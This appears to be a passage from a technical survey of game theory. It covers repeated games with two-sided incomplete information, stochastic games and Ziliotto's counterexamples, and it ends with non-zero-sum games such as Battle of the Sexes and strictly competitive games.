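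The two sides are equal if $u$ is convex in $q$ for every $p$. In that case $\operatorname{vex}_q u=u$, so Alice can guarantee $\operatorname{cav}_p u$, and Bob can hold her to this amount without revealing anything. The two sides are also equal if $u$ is concave in $p$ for every $q$. But $u$ need not have either shape. According to Renault, the matrices can be chosen so that $u$ is as close as we like to any continuous function of $p$ and $q$.

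### A game in which the bounds differ

Mertens and Zamir published an example in 1971 in which Alice's type is $a$ or $a'$, Bob's is $b$ or $b'$, and all four combinations are equally likely. Alice chooses top or bottom, and Bob chooses one of four columns. For each pair of types, one row pays 0 in every column. The other row pays Alice the following amounts:

| Types | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
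|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a,\,b$ | Bottom | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $a,\,b'$ | Top | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| $a',\,b$ | Top | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| $a',\,b'$ | Bottom | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Let $p$ be the probability of $a$ and $q$ the probability of $b$. In the average matrix, the top row is $(p-q)$ times $(1,-1,1,-1)$, and the bottom row is $(1-p-q)$ times $(1,-1,-1,1)$. The four columns contain every combination of signs, so Bob always has a column in which neither row pays Alice a positive amount. She picks the row with the smaller loss, and therefore

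$$u(p,q)=-\min\big(|p-q|,\;|1-p-q|\big).$$

If we draw the possible beliefs as a square, $u$ is 0 on its two diagonals and negative everywhere else. Alice wants the beliefs to end up on a diagonal, and Bob wants them to end up far from both. Each player can move only one coordinate, by revealing information about their own type.

If Bob reveals first, $q$ is fixed, and Alice can then split Bob's belief from $p=1/2$ to $q$ or $1-q$ with equal probability. Both points are on a diagonal, so she gets 0. This works for every $q$, so $\operatorname{vex}_q\operatorname{cav}_p u=0$ at the even prior.

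Now suppose Alice reveals first and settles on some $p$ between 0 and 1/2. If Bob reveals nothing, Alice gets $u(p,\tfrac12)=-(\tfrac12-p)$. If he reveals his type completely, she gets $-p$. No partial disclosure is better for him than both of these, so she gets

$$\operatorname{vex}_q u(p,\tfrac12)=-\max\big(p,\;\tfrac12-p\big).$$

This is highest at $p=1/4$ and, by symmetry, at $p=3/4$, where it is −1/4. She can reach these two points by splitting the prior, so $\operatorname{cav}_p\operatorname{vex}_q u=-1/4$. If she revealed nothing, Bob could hold her to −1/2 by revealing everything.

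The bounds are therefore −1/4 and 0, the numbers that Renault gives, and the game has no uniform value.

### Why both players want to wait

In this example, each player does better by 1/4 if the other reveals first. An infinitely repeated game has no last stage, so both can keep waiting.

Alice might try to get around this by revealing something only after Bob has. The proof that she cannot guarantee more than $\operatorname{cav}_p\operatorname{vex}_q u$ shows why this fails. Suppose Bob knows her strategy.

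1. He works out how much her strategy could ever reveal. The measure is the expected sum of the squared movements of his belief, made as large as possible by his own choice of actions. By the martingale calculation of the previous section, this sum is at most $\sum_kp^k(1-p^k)$.
2. He finds a plan that comes very close to this maximum within some number of stages $N$, and he follows it. Renault notes that the plan can be deterministic and independent of Bob's type, so Bob gives nothing away while he follows it.
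3. From then on, Alice's actions reveal almost nothing new, whatever Bob does. If his belief is now $p_N$, he can hold her to about $\operatorname{vex}_q u(p_N,q)$ by revealing whatever suits him. Since his beliefs average to $p$, the overall average is at most about $\operatorname{cav}_p\operatorname{vex}_q u(p,q)$.

Alice sees Bob's actions but not his strategy, and what an action reveals about his type depends on that strategy. If she waits for certain moves before revealing her information, Bob can make those moves regardless of his type, and she learns nothing from them. Alice can do the same to him if she knows his strategy.

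Bob's plan may take a very long time, but its $N$ stages don't affect an average over infinitely many stages, whereas they do affect the average in a game with a fixed number of stages. In such a game, Alice can hold back some of her information until Bob has little time left to profit from his reply. Bob faces the same deadline, and any information he has not used by the last stage is worthless to him.

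### The Mertens–Zamir equations

The values of the finite games therefore depend on a compromise between revealing too early and too late. Mertens and Zamir proved that $v_n(p,q)$ always converges as $n$ grows, and that the discounted values converge to the same limit. This limit value $v$ is the only continuous function that satisfies both of the following equations:

$$v=\operatorname{vex}_q\max(u,v),\qquad v=\operatorname{cav}_p\min(u,v).$$

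The equation with cav describes what Alice should do at given beliefs. If $u\ge v$, she can ignore her type for now, because non-revealing play earns her at least $v$. If $u<v$, non-revealing play would earn her less than $v$, but the equation implies that she can split Bob's belief into points where $u\ge v$ without lowering the average of $v$.

By the equation with vex, Bob can ignore his type if $u\le v$ and has to reveal something if $u>v$. So exactly one player needs to reveal information at any pair of beliefs where $u$ and $v$ differ, and neither does where they are equal.

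If Bob has only one type, he has nothing to reveal, so vex changes nothing and the first equation becomes $v=\max(u,v)$. Then $v\ge u$, so $\min(u,v)=u$, and the second equation becomes $v=\operatorname{cav}_p u$. The theorem of Aumann and Maschler is therefore a special case.

*The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (Gensbittel and Renault, 2018) extends the theorem to types that change over time and sketches why $v_n$ converges to $v$. Because an $n$-stage game has a value, we can suppose that Alice knows Bob's strategy when she chooses hers. After each stage she computes both players' beliefs and follows the rule above.

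- **Her own disclosures** do not lower the expected value of $v$ at the current beliefs.
- **Bob's disclosures** cannot lower it either, because $v$ is convex in $q$ and her beliefs average to her previous belief.
- **Bob's use of his information** may reduce her payoff at a stage below $u$, but by the martingale bound of the previous section these losses add up to at most a constant times $\sqrt n$.

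Her average payoff is therefore at least $v(p,q)$ minus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. Bob can keep it to at most $v(p,q)$ plus a similar term, so $v_n$ converges to $v$ at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ or faster.

The equations have only one solution. Suppose that $v$ and $w$ both solve them and that $w$ is larger than $v$ somewhere. Among the pairs of beliefs where $w-v$ is largest, choose one that is not an average of others. The equation $w=\operatorname{cav}_p\min(u,w)$ expresses $w$ at this pair as an average over a split of $p$. Since $v$ is concave in $p$, $w-v$ must also be largest at every point of the split. The split must then be trivial, because the pair is not an average of others, so $w\le u$ there. The same reasoning applied to $v=\operatorname{vex}_q\max(u,v)$ gives $v\ge u$. Hence $w\le u\le v$ at this pair, which contradicts $w>v$. Laraki and Sorin describe a comparison of this kind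 as one of Mertens and Zamir's proofs.

Alice can follow this rule only if she knows Bob's strategy, the same difficulty that Bob faced in the previous section. Laraki and Sorin explain how to avoid it by using different variables. In Bob's version, he keeps one number for each of Alice's possible types, and these numbers play a role similar to the payoff targets in his approachability strategy. He also tracks what his actions have revealed about his own type, which he can compute because he knows his own strategy. He needs only these two things and the number of stages left to play optimally.

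### The limit value in the example

In the example of Mertens and Zamir, solving the two equations gives $v=-1/8$ at the even prior, halfway between the bounds. More generally,

$$v(p,\tfrac12)=-\max\big(\tfrac18,\;|p-\tfrac12|\big),$$

and $v(\tfrac12,q)$ is −1/8 for every $q$ from 1/4 to 3/4.

At $p=q=1/2$, $u=0$, which is above $v$, so Bob has to reveal something. He can split Alice's belief into 3/8 and 5/8. At both points $u=-1/8$, so neither player needs to reveal any more.

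Suppose Alice's belief is now 3/8 and she tries to get back to a diagonal by splitting Bob's belief into 3/8 and 5/8. This returns $u$ to 0. But Bob can then split her belief again, from 3/8 to 1/4 or 1/2, which brings $u$ back to −1/8 in every case, so she gains nothing from her disclosure.

We can also approach the limit value from the two bounds. Laraki and Sorin describe a procedure that starts from $c_1=\operatorname{cav}_p\operatorname{vex}_q u$ and repeatedly computes

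$$c_{m+1}=\operatorname{cav}_p\operatorname{vex}_q\max(c_m,u).$$

Each repetition allows one more exchange of information. Alice reveals something, then Bob does, and they either stop and play the non-revealing game or continue with the exchanges already counted in $c_m$, whichever is better for Alice. At the even prior, the first step gives −1/4 and the second gives −1/6. The procedure with the operations reversed approaches its limit from above, giving 0 and then about −0.086. Both sequences converge to −1/8.

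The equations rarely lead to a simple formula for $v$. Gensbittel and Renault point out that $v$ is hard to compute from the matrices, and that in some of Mertens and Zamir's examples polynomial equations and inequalities cannot describe it.

### When the players know different things about the length

The limit value applies when both players know the number of stages. *The value of two-person zero-sum repeated games with incomplete information* (2012) shows that any number between the two bounds is the value of some long finite game in which the number of stages is uncertain and the players have different information about it. In the example, the value of a long game can therefore be anything between −1/4 and 0, with the same matrices and priors, depending on what each player knows about when the game ends. This fits the explanation above, since a player who knows more about when the game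 ends can better judge how long to wait.

The difference in information matters here, not the uncertainty itself. *Repeated games with public uncertain duration process* studies games in which both players are equally uncertain about the length, and extends earlier results showing that the value of such games approaches the usual limit value as the expected length grows.

### Types that are not independent

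Two firms that buy the same raw material may have related costs, so each can infer something about its rival's costs from its own. Suppose chance draws the pair of types $(k,l)$ from a joint distribution $\pi$. Alice's action can depend on $k$ but not on $l$, so it changes the public probability of each pair by a factor that depends only on $k$. She can therefore reach only some of the possible joint beliefs, and the concavification can use only those. The same restriction applies to Bob and the convexification. Renault reports that both bounds and the Mertens–Zamir equations remain valid with these changes.

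*Differential games with asymmetric and correlated information* (2014) states the equations in this form. It also reports that the limit does not depend on how the players weight the stages, as long as the largest weight on any stage tends to 0.

The uniform value can fail to exist even if Alice knows everything about the payoffs. Castellon Koltun and colleagues cite a 1985 result of Sorin and Zamir about games in which Alice knows the state but not what Bob believes about it, for example because Bob received a private hint. Bob then has private information too, but only about his own beliefs.

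Castellon Koltun and colleagues state this result, and the one for games with two-sided information, by saying that the "asymptotic value" may not exist. They mean what we call the uniform value. Laraki and Sorin use "asymptotic value" for the limit value, which does exist in the repeated games of this section. Many papers call the two bounds the maxmin ($\operatorname{cav}_p\operatorname{vex}_q u$) and the minmax ($\operatorname{vex}_q\operatorname{cav}_p u$) of the infinite game.

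### No uniform equilibrium

If a zero-sum game has no uniform value, it has no uniform equilibrium either. As in the previous section, each strategy in a uniform equilibrium would guarantee the long-run average payoff by itself, which would make that payoff the uniform value.

In the example, Bob can answer any strategy of Alice's with one that holds her to about −1/4 in every sufficiently long game, and Alice can answer any strategy of Bob's with one that earns her about 0. For any pair of strategies, the gains from switching to these replies add up to about 1/4, so at least one player can gain about 1/8 or more. The game therefore has no approximate uniform equilibrium in which both players' possible gains stay below 1/8 by a fixed margin.

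Each $n$-stage version of the same game still has equilibria. They all have payoff $v_n$, which is close to −1/8 when $n$ is large, and their strategies are interchangeable. But no fixed pair of strategies remains close to equilibrium in all sufficiently long games.

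## Games whose state changes over time

In the previous section, both players could keep waiting because their types never changed, so a secret was as useful after a thousand stages as at the start. If the state keeps changing at random, old information loses its usefulness and a uniform value may exist again. But a changing state also creates a new difficulty, because actions at one stage affect which payoffs are available later.

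### A state that both players see

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) studies stochastic games, in which both players always see the state. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2018) describes this as the first general model of a dynamic game. In Shapley's version, there are finitely many states, and play may end after any stage. If play ends with probability $\lambda$ after every stage, the expected total payoff is the $\lambda$-discounted payoff divided by $\lambda$, so the game is equivalent to the $\lambda$-discounted game.

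Suppose the players already knew what each state is worth from the next stage on, and call these numbers $w(z')$. In state $z$ they would then face an ordinary matrix game with entries

$$\lambda\,g(i,j,z)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{z'}P(z'\mid z,i,j)\,w(z').$$

Let $(Tw)(z)$ be the value of this matrix. The true values must satisfy $v=Tv$, and exactly one $v$ does. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) gives the proof in detail, in four steps.

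1. If no entry of a matrix changes by more than $d$, its value changes by at most $d$, because the guarantee of every strategy changes by at most $d$.
2. If $w$ and $w'$ differ by at most $d$ in every state, the matrices differ by at most $(1-\lambda)d$, and so do $Tw$ and $Tw'$. A map that shrinks distances in this way is a contraction.
3. Applying $T$ again and again therefore leads to a limit $v$ with $v=Tv$, whatever the starting guess. If there were two solutions, the distance between them would be at most $1-\lambda$ times itself, so it would be zero.
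4. Payoffs after stage $t$ contribute at most $(1-\lambda)^tM$, where $M$ is the largest stage payoff in absolute value. A player who uses an optimal strategy of the matrix for the current state at every stage therefore guarantees $v$.

The strategies in step 4 are stationary, which means that they depend only on the current state and not on how play got there.

The Big Match is a famous example. The game continues as long as Alice plays bottom, but once she plays top, the payoff of that stage repeats forever.

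| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| Bottom | 0, then continue | 1, then continue |

With $\lambda=1/2$ and a starting guess of 0, applying $T$ repeatedly gives 1/3, then 4/9, then 13/27. The error shrinks by a factor of three each time, and the limit is 1/2. The value is 1/2 for every $\lambda$. Bob plays left half the time, and Alice plays top with probability $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

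### Long play with an observed state

As $\lambda$ falls, Alice's probability of playing top in the Big Match goes to 0. No stationary strategy guarantees her more than 0 in the long run, although the discounted value is always 1/2. If she plays top with any fixed positive probability, Bob can always play right, and she eventually gets 0 forever. If she never plays top, Bob can hold her to 0 by always playing left.

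*Stochastic games have a value* (Mertens and Neyman, 1982) proved that history-dependent strategies solve this problem in every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. Bewley and Kohlberg had already shown that the discounted values converge, because $v_\lambda$ can be written as a series in fractional powers of $\lambda$. Mertens and Neyman showed that the limit is a uniform value and that, for a given margin of error, the same strategies secure it from every initial state.

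In their strategy, Alice tracks how her payoffs compare with the value of the states she has been in. She plays the optimal strategy of a discounted game, but adjusts the discount rate so that she acts less patiently when she has done badly and more patiently when she has done well. In the Big Match, if Bob plays left too often, Alice earns little and becomes more likely to play top, which makes left dangerous for him. If he plays right too often, she collects her payoffs and rarely risks playing top.

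Monash had independently announced a weaker theorem, in which the number of stages before a player's guarantee takes effect could depend on the opponent's strategy. This does not establish a uniform value, because Bob could choose a strategy that delays Alice's guarantee for as long as he liked.

### A changing state that only one player sees

In Renault's 2006 model, the state follows a Markov chain, so the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and not on the players' actions. Alice privately sees each new state. Bob knows the transition probabilities and sees Alice's actions. Gensbittel and Renault report that this game always has a uniform value.

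The earlier game, which pays 1 at top-left in state A, 1 at bottom-right in state B, and 0 otherwise, had a long-run value of 1/4 with a fixed state and an even prior. In the version considered here, the state switches with probability 1/3 after each stage.

- **When Bob's belief is 1/2,** Alice plays top in A and bottom in B. She earns 1/2 on average and reveals the state, but because the state may switch, Bob's next belief in it is only 2/3.
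- **When Bob's belief in A is 2/3,** she plays bottom in B and tosses a fair coin in A. She earns 1/3 whichever column he picks. Top has probability 1/3 and reveals A, so his next belief in A is again 2/3. Bottom has probability 2/3 and takes his belief back to 1/2. When his belief in B is 2/3, she does the mirror image.

Bob's belief is 1/2 in two-fifths of all stages, so Alice averages $\tfrac25\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac35\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac25$. She cannot do better in the long run. If Bob plays the better column for his belief, her expected payoff at a stage exceeds 2/5 by at most three-fifths of the expected rise in the distance between his belief and 1/2. After the first stage, that distance is at most 1/6, so the total of these excesses is bounded above.

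The value is higher than with a fixed state because Bob's information goes out of date, which lets Alice use hers repeatedly. If the state switched with probability 1/2, Bob would learn nothing useful from the past, and Alice would get 1/2 at every stage.

Some chains have several groups of states, and once the chain enters a group it never leaves. Alice's information about the group then stays accurate permanently, so she has to limit how much of it she reveals, as she would with a fixed state. Renault's formula for the value closely resembles cav u, but in the non-revealing game Alice may use the current state as long as she does not reveal the group. The formula is hard to use because that game takes many stages and has no simple matrix. Gensbittel and Renault note that even one of Renault's own examples has been solved only for particular transition probabilities.

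*On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (Shaiderman, 2025) shows that if the chain starts from a stationary distribution, Alice's discounted value never rises as the players become more patient. If the chain also converges to this distribution from every starting state, the distance between the value and its limit shrinks faster than $\lambda^\alpha$ for every $\alpha<1$. The standard bound for a fixed state is only of order $\sqrt\lambda$.

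### An informed player who controls the state

A firm may know the condition of its own machines and also decide how well to maintain them. Renault covers such cases by proving that every finite game has a uniform value if Alice always knows the state and everything Bob has observed, and Bob's actions affect neither the next state nor the signal he receives about it. The theorem includes the Markov chain games above and Aumann and Maschler's games with a fixed state as special cases.

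The proof treats Bob's belief as the state. Alice can compute this belief, and only her behaviour can influence it, so Bob has no reason to plan ahead. The game therefore reduces to Alice's problem of planning how to steer his belief. The payoff she can expect changes only gradually as the belief changes, and Renault uses this to find plans that are nearly optimal for every sufficiently long horizon.

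His formula for the value is

$$\sup_{m\ge0}\ \inf_{n\ge1}\ v_{m,n},$$

where $v_{m,n}$ is the value of the game that counts only the average payoff from stage $m+1$ to stage $m+n$. Alice can spend the first $m$ stages reaching a good position, but from then on she must do well however soon or late the game ends.

When both players had fixed types, the uniform value did not exist because each player wanted the other to reveal first. Here Bob has nothing to reveal, and he cannot affect how Alice moves the state.

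### Two independent chains

Gensbittel and Renault studied games in which both players have secrets that change over time. Alice sees one Markov chain, Bob sees another that is independent of hers, and both chains determine the payoffs. They proved that the limit value always exists and solves the Mertens–Zamir equations, with $u$ replaced by the limit value of a game in which neither player reveals anything about the permanent group of their own chain.

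A uniform value need not exist, because it can fail to exist when types are fixed, and fixed types are the special case of chains that never move. It does exist if each chain can reach every state from every other and is aperiodic. Each chain then has a long-run distribution that does not depend on where it started.

1. For $T_0$ stages she ignores her state. Bob's belief about it drifts back to the long-run distribution, and what she knew about his state becomes equally irrelevant.
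2. For the next $T_1$ stages, with $T_1$ much larger than $T_0$, she plays an optimal strategy of the $T_1$-stage game that starts from the two long-run distributions.
3. She forgets everything and starts again.

In one of Gensbittel and Renault's examples, Alice's state switches with probability 1/3 at each stage. Whatever Bob believes at first, ten stages without new information bring his belief within 0.00001 of 1/2, so the pauses barely reduce her payoff. Bob can use the same kind of strategy, and the payoff Alice can guarantee equals the limit Bob can hold her to. Neither player gains from waiting for a disclosure, because anything the other reveals soon stops being useful.

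The change in state matters here only because it is random. If Alice's state alternates between $a$ and $b$, anyone who learns it once knows it at every later stage. Grouping the stages in pairs turns this game into one with a fixed type, and both players may again want to wait.

### Discounted values that oscillate

Mertens conjectured that the limit value exists in every finite zero-sum game, whatever the rules for how the state moves and what the players observe. He also conjectured that the maximiser can secure this value in all long games if she sees everything the minimiser sees. Ziliotto (2016), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, disproved both conjectures with a single game that has seven states and two actions per player.

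Play moves between Alice's side, where the payoff is 0, and Bob's side, where it is 1, so each player wants to leave their own side. Only the actions of the player whose side is in play matter, and at every stage that player continues or quits. The state on each side is either dangerous or safe. Quitting from a safe state moves play to the other side, where the state is dangerous at first. Quitting from a dangerous state fixes the current payoff forever.

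Neither player sees whether the state is safe, but both see all actions and the same signals. Whenever Alice continues, a good or a bad signal appears with equal probability. A good signal halves the probability of danger, and a bad one means the state is certainly dangerous. After $n$ good signals in a row, she can quit with a risk of $2^{-n}$. Bob's risk falls by a factor of four after every second good signal, so he can choose only among risks of 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on. The oscillation then arises in five steps.

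1. Waiting for $n$ good signals in a row takes $2^{n+1}-2$ stages on average, or about $2/r$ stages for a small risk $r=2^{-n}$.
2. When the players are patient, a player who quits at risk $r$ loses about $2\lambda/r$ of the total payoff by waiting and $r$ by taking the risk. The sum $r+2\lambda/r$ is smallest at $r=\sqrt{2\lambda}$.
3. Alice and Bob each want to keep this cost low, whatever the other does. If their costs per visit are $c_A$ and $c_B$, the value is about $c_B/(c_A+c_B)$, because Alice receives 1 during Bob's delays and failures and 0 during her own.
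4. If $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ is a power of 1/4, both can choose it. Their costs are equal and the value is about 1/2.
5. If $\lambda$ is four times smaller, $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ is half as large. Alice can still match it, but Bob has to take a risk twice or half as large, which raises his cost by a quarter. The value is then about 5/9.

| | $\lambda=2^{-21}$ | $\lambda=2^{-23}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal risk $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-11}$ |
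| Alice's risk | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-11}$ |
| Bob's risk | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-10}$ or $2^{-12}$ |
| Alice's cost, in units of $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ | 2 | 2 |
| Bob's cost, in the same units | 2 | 5/2 |
| Value | about 1/2 | about 5/9 |

As $\lambda$ falls, steps 4 and 5 alternate forever, so the discounted values have no limit. The second conjecture also fails, because Alice sees everything Bob sees and yet there is no limit value for her to secure.

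Each of these discounted games has one value and interchangeable equilibria, but the values oscillate instead of converging as the players become more patient. Bewley and Kohlberg's series rules out such oscillation when the players observe the state and there are finitely many states. These games have only seven states, but the players' common belief can take infinitely many values, so the best risk to take keeps changing as patience grows.

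Ziliotto also widened the gaps between the available risks. The discounted values then oscillate between 1/2 and a number that can be arbitrarily close to 1, and if the gaps are wide enough, the $n$-stage values do not converge either. He found similar games in which the players get no signals about the state, and one in which Bob always knows the state and Alice never does. In the last game, Alice also influences the state, which Renault's assumption of an informed controller excludes.

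### States that change at most once

In Ziliotto's game, play can cross from one side to the other and back many times, and the danger returns at each crossing. An absorbing game, such as the Big Match, has only one state that play can leave, so the state changes at most once. In *Mertens conjectures in absorbing games with incomplete information*, Ziliotto (2021) studies absorbing games in which each player has a fixed private type, drawn independently, and proves that every finite game of this kind has a limit value. If only Alice has private information, she can also secure the limit value with one strategy in all sufficiently long games. The theorem does not show that Bob has a matching strategy, so it does not establish a uniform value.

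The proof replaces the players' beliefs with points on a finite grid, which turns the game into one with finitely many observed states. Small errors in such an approximation usually build up over a long game. Ziliotto controls them by showing that the players can do nearly as well with strategies that keep the total movement of beliefs bounded.

He now conjectures that both of Mertens's claims hold whenever the non-public part of the state never returns to a value it has left. This condition would cover fixed types and ordinary stochastic games, but not his counterexample, where the hidden state can become dangerous again after being safe.

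### Continuous time

Making the stages shorter can remove the oscillation. *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration and Public Signals* (Novikov, 2024) describes a game similar to Ziliotto's that has no limit value when each stage lasts one unit of time. A limit value does exist if the stages first shrink towards zero, with payoffs and the chances of leaving a state scaled to match, and the players become more patient only afterwards. In finite games whose state both players see, the limit values for unit stages and for vanishing stages either both exist and are equal, or both fail to exist.

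In a differential game, the players steer the state continuously, as a pursuer and an evader do. Cardaliaguet proved that such a game, played over a fixed period, has a value when each player has an independent private type, and *Differential games with asymmetric and correlated information* extends this to correlated types. Both results need some regularity and Isaacs' condition, which roughly means that it makes no difference who commits first to an action for the next instant. In a repeated game with a fixed state, Alice can reveal all the information she is going to reveal at the start. Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2025) point out in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* that in a differential game the informed player may have to reveal information at several different moments.

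In a stopping game, or Dynkin game, each player decides only when to stop, and the payment depends on who stops first and when. *Martingale theory for Dynkin games with asymmetric information* (De Angelis, Palczewski and Smith, 2025) builds on a 2022 theorem that such games have a value and a saddle point (an equilibrium of a zero-sum game) under almost any pattern of private information. The theorem assumes that each player prefers the other to stop first and ranks a tie between the two outcomes, and it lets players randomise when they stop. Without randomisation, some simple games have no saddle point.

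The 2025 paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a pair of strategies to be a saddle point. The conditions concern the payoff each player still expects, given what that player has seen so far. The maximiser's expected payoff can never be below what stopping at once would yield, and the minimiser's can never be above it. A player stops only when the expected payoff equals the payoff from stopping. Once the players have private information, their expectations generally differ, so no single number describes the value during play. The expectations agree only when averaged given what both players knew at the start.

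## How both properties fail when payoffs do not sum to zero

Each of Ziliotto's discounted games still has a single value and interchangeable equilibria. When two players share some interests, both properties can fail even in a one-stage game with two actions per player and no private information.

### Battle of the Sexes

Alice and Bob want to spend the evening together, but each has to choose between a concert and a film without knowing the other's choice. Alice prefers the concert and Bob the film. Game theorists call this game Battle of the Sexes. Each cell gives Alice's payoff first:

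| | Bob: concert | Bob: film |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: concert | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice: film | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at the concert and meeting at the film are both equilibria. There is also a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each player goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3 from either choice. The three equilibria have payoffs (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2/3, 2/3), so the game has no single equilibrium payoff.

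The strategies are not exchangeable either. If Alice plays her part of the concert equilibrium and Bob plays his part of the film equilibrium, both end up alone with a payoff of 0, and either would gain by joining the other.

To see where the chain of inequalities breaks, let $(x,y)$ be the concert equilibrium and $(x',y')$ the film equilibrium. The chain would require Alice's payoffs to satisfy

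$$2\ \ge\ 0\ \ge\ 1\ \ge\ 0\ \ge\ 2.$$

Steps 1 and 3 hold, but steps 2 and 4 fail because they rely on the players having opposed interests. In step 2, Alice is at the film and Bob considers leaving it for the concert. He would lose 2 by leaving. In a zero-sum game Alice would then gain 2, but here she would lose too, because she would be left alone.

An equilibrium strategy also may not give a player the best payoff she can guarantee. If Alice goes to the concert with probability 1/3, she expects 2/3 whatever Bob does. She can't guarantee more, because Bob can hold her to 2/3 by going to the concert with probability 1/3. Her expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium is also 2/3, but there she goes to the concert with probability 2/3, which guarantees her only 1/3. Her equilibrium probabilities make Bob indifferent between his two choices, so they depend on his payoffs and not on hers.

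If both players use their guaranteeing strategies, each again expects 2/3. But this is not an equilibrium, because Alice could then get 4/3 by always going to the concert.

It is not obvious why a player should use an equilibrium strategy that pays no more than a guarantee. According to Seven (2026), in *Maximin vs Nash*, Harsanyi called games of this kind "unprofitable" and thought it more rational to play for the guarantee in them. Seven also gives a game in which playing for the guarantee does better than equilibrium:

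| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| Centre | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| Bottom | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose their three actions with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and each has an expected payoff of 5.75. A player can guarantee at most 5.5, by never using the first action and choosing the other two with probabilities 5/8 and 3/8. If both players do this, each has an expected payoff of 6.125, which is more than in equilibrium, although either could gain by deviating.

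### Each property can fail without the other

In Nash's example from the first section, Alice and Bob can in effect each give the other a dollar at no cost to themselves, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium but the payoffs vary. Steps 2 and 4 of the chain fail in this game because Bob's choice whether to give the dollar affects Alice's payoff but not his own.

In the next game, the payoffs are unique but the strategies are not exchangeable:

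| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Alice always gets 1, and Bob gets 1 unless the outcome is top-right. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if Bob always plays left or Alice always plays bottom, and every equilibrium gives both players 1. Both (top, left) and (bottom, right) are equilibria, but if Alice plays top from the first and Bob plays right from the second, Bob gets 0 and would switch to left. All the inequalities in the chain hold here because Alice's payoff never changes. In a zero-sum game, Bob's payoff would then never change either.

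### Nash's solvable games

Nash called a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable. He called a solvable game strongly solvable if, whenever one player switches from an equilibrium strategy without lowering their own payoff, the result is another equilibrium. The free-dollar game is strongly solvable. The one-card poker game is solvable but not strongly solvable, because Alice can switch to always betting without lowering her payoff, and always betting is not part of any equilibrium.

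Nash also defined upper and lower values, in a different sense from the one used so far. A player's upper and lower values are their highest and lowest equilibrium payoffs. If the two are equal, the player has a value. In Battle of the Sexes, each player has an upper value of 2 and a lower value of 2/3. Neither player has a value in the free-dollar game, although it is solvable. The top-bottom game above is not solvable, but both players have a value.

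A game can have both properties and still turn out badly for everyone. One of Nash's examples is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best to act selfishly but both would be better off if neither did:

| | Bob: soft | Bob: tough |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: soft | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| Alice: tough | 10, −10 | −1, −1 |

A player gets 9 more by being tough than by being soft, whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to be tough. This makes the game strongly solvable, with a value of −1 for each player. Each would get 1 if both were soft.

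For games that are not solvable, Nash defined a sub-solution, a set of interchangeable equilibria to which no equilibrium can be added without losing interchangeability. Each of the three equilibria in Battle of the Sexes is a sub-solution by itself. The top-bottom game has two sub-solutions. In one, Bob plays left and Alice does anything, and in the other, Alice plays bottom and Bob does anything. Every game has at least one sub-solution, but when there are several, the definition gives the players no way to choose among them.

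Players can fail to coordinate even when their interests are identical. In another of Nash's unsolvable examples, both get 1 if their actions match and −10 if they do not. Another example resembles Battle of the Sexes, except that both players lose if their actions do not match. Nash remarked that "empirical tests" showed a tendency toward one of its two pure equilibria. In that equilibrium, each player's action risks a loss of at most 1, while each action in the other equilibrium risks a loss of 4.

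### Strictly competitive games

Both properties still hold in strictly competitive games, where any change of strategies, pure or mixed, that is better for one player is worse for the other. For example, a zero-sum game remains strictly competitive if Bob also receives a fixed fee for playing, or if we measure his payoffs in cents and Alice's in dollars.

For decades, some authors treated strictly competitive games as more general than zero-sum games, while others, including Aumann, stated without proof that they were just zero-sum games with rescaled payoffs. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved Aumann's claim for finite games in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009), showing that Bob's payoff is always a constant minus a positive multiple of Alice's. One of their two proofs compares a table $A$ of Alice's payoffs with a table $B$ of Bob's payoffs with their signs reversed.

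1. Rescale both tables so that their entries run from 0 to 1. Because the game is strictly competitive, the highest entries of $A$ and $B$ are in the same cells, and so are the lowest.
2. Suppose that the tables still differ somewhere, and choose the cell where the difference is largest. Alice's payoff in this cell must be strictly between 0 and 1.
3. Move the players' mixed strategies gradually from a lowest cell to a highest one. At some point on the way, Alice's expected payoff equals her payoff in the chosen cell. Strict competitiveness implies that the same is true for $B$, so the average difference between the tables at that point equals the largest difference.
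4. This is impossible, because the average gives some weight to a highest cell, where the difference is zero.

Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extended the theorem to games with infinitely many strategies. One of their proofs uses only three strategy pairs at a time, which form a finite game. Two pairs with different payoffs determine the constant and the multiple, and the payoffs of any third pair must fit them.

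The following game from *Strictly Competitive Games* satisfies the condition for pure strategies but not for mixed ones:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 2, 5 | 1, 6 |

Alice and Bob rank the six cells in opposite orders, but both can still prefer one cell to a mixture of others. If Alice plays bottom and Bob plays left with probability 0.55 and right otherwise, Alice's expected payoff is 3.75 and Bob's is 2.7. Both would prefer top-middle, where Alice gets 4 and Bob gets 3. In games like this, the chain applies only to pure equilibria, and this game has none.

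### Almost strictly competitive games

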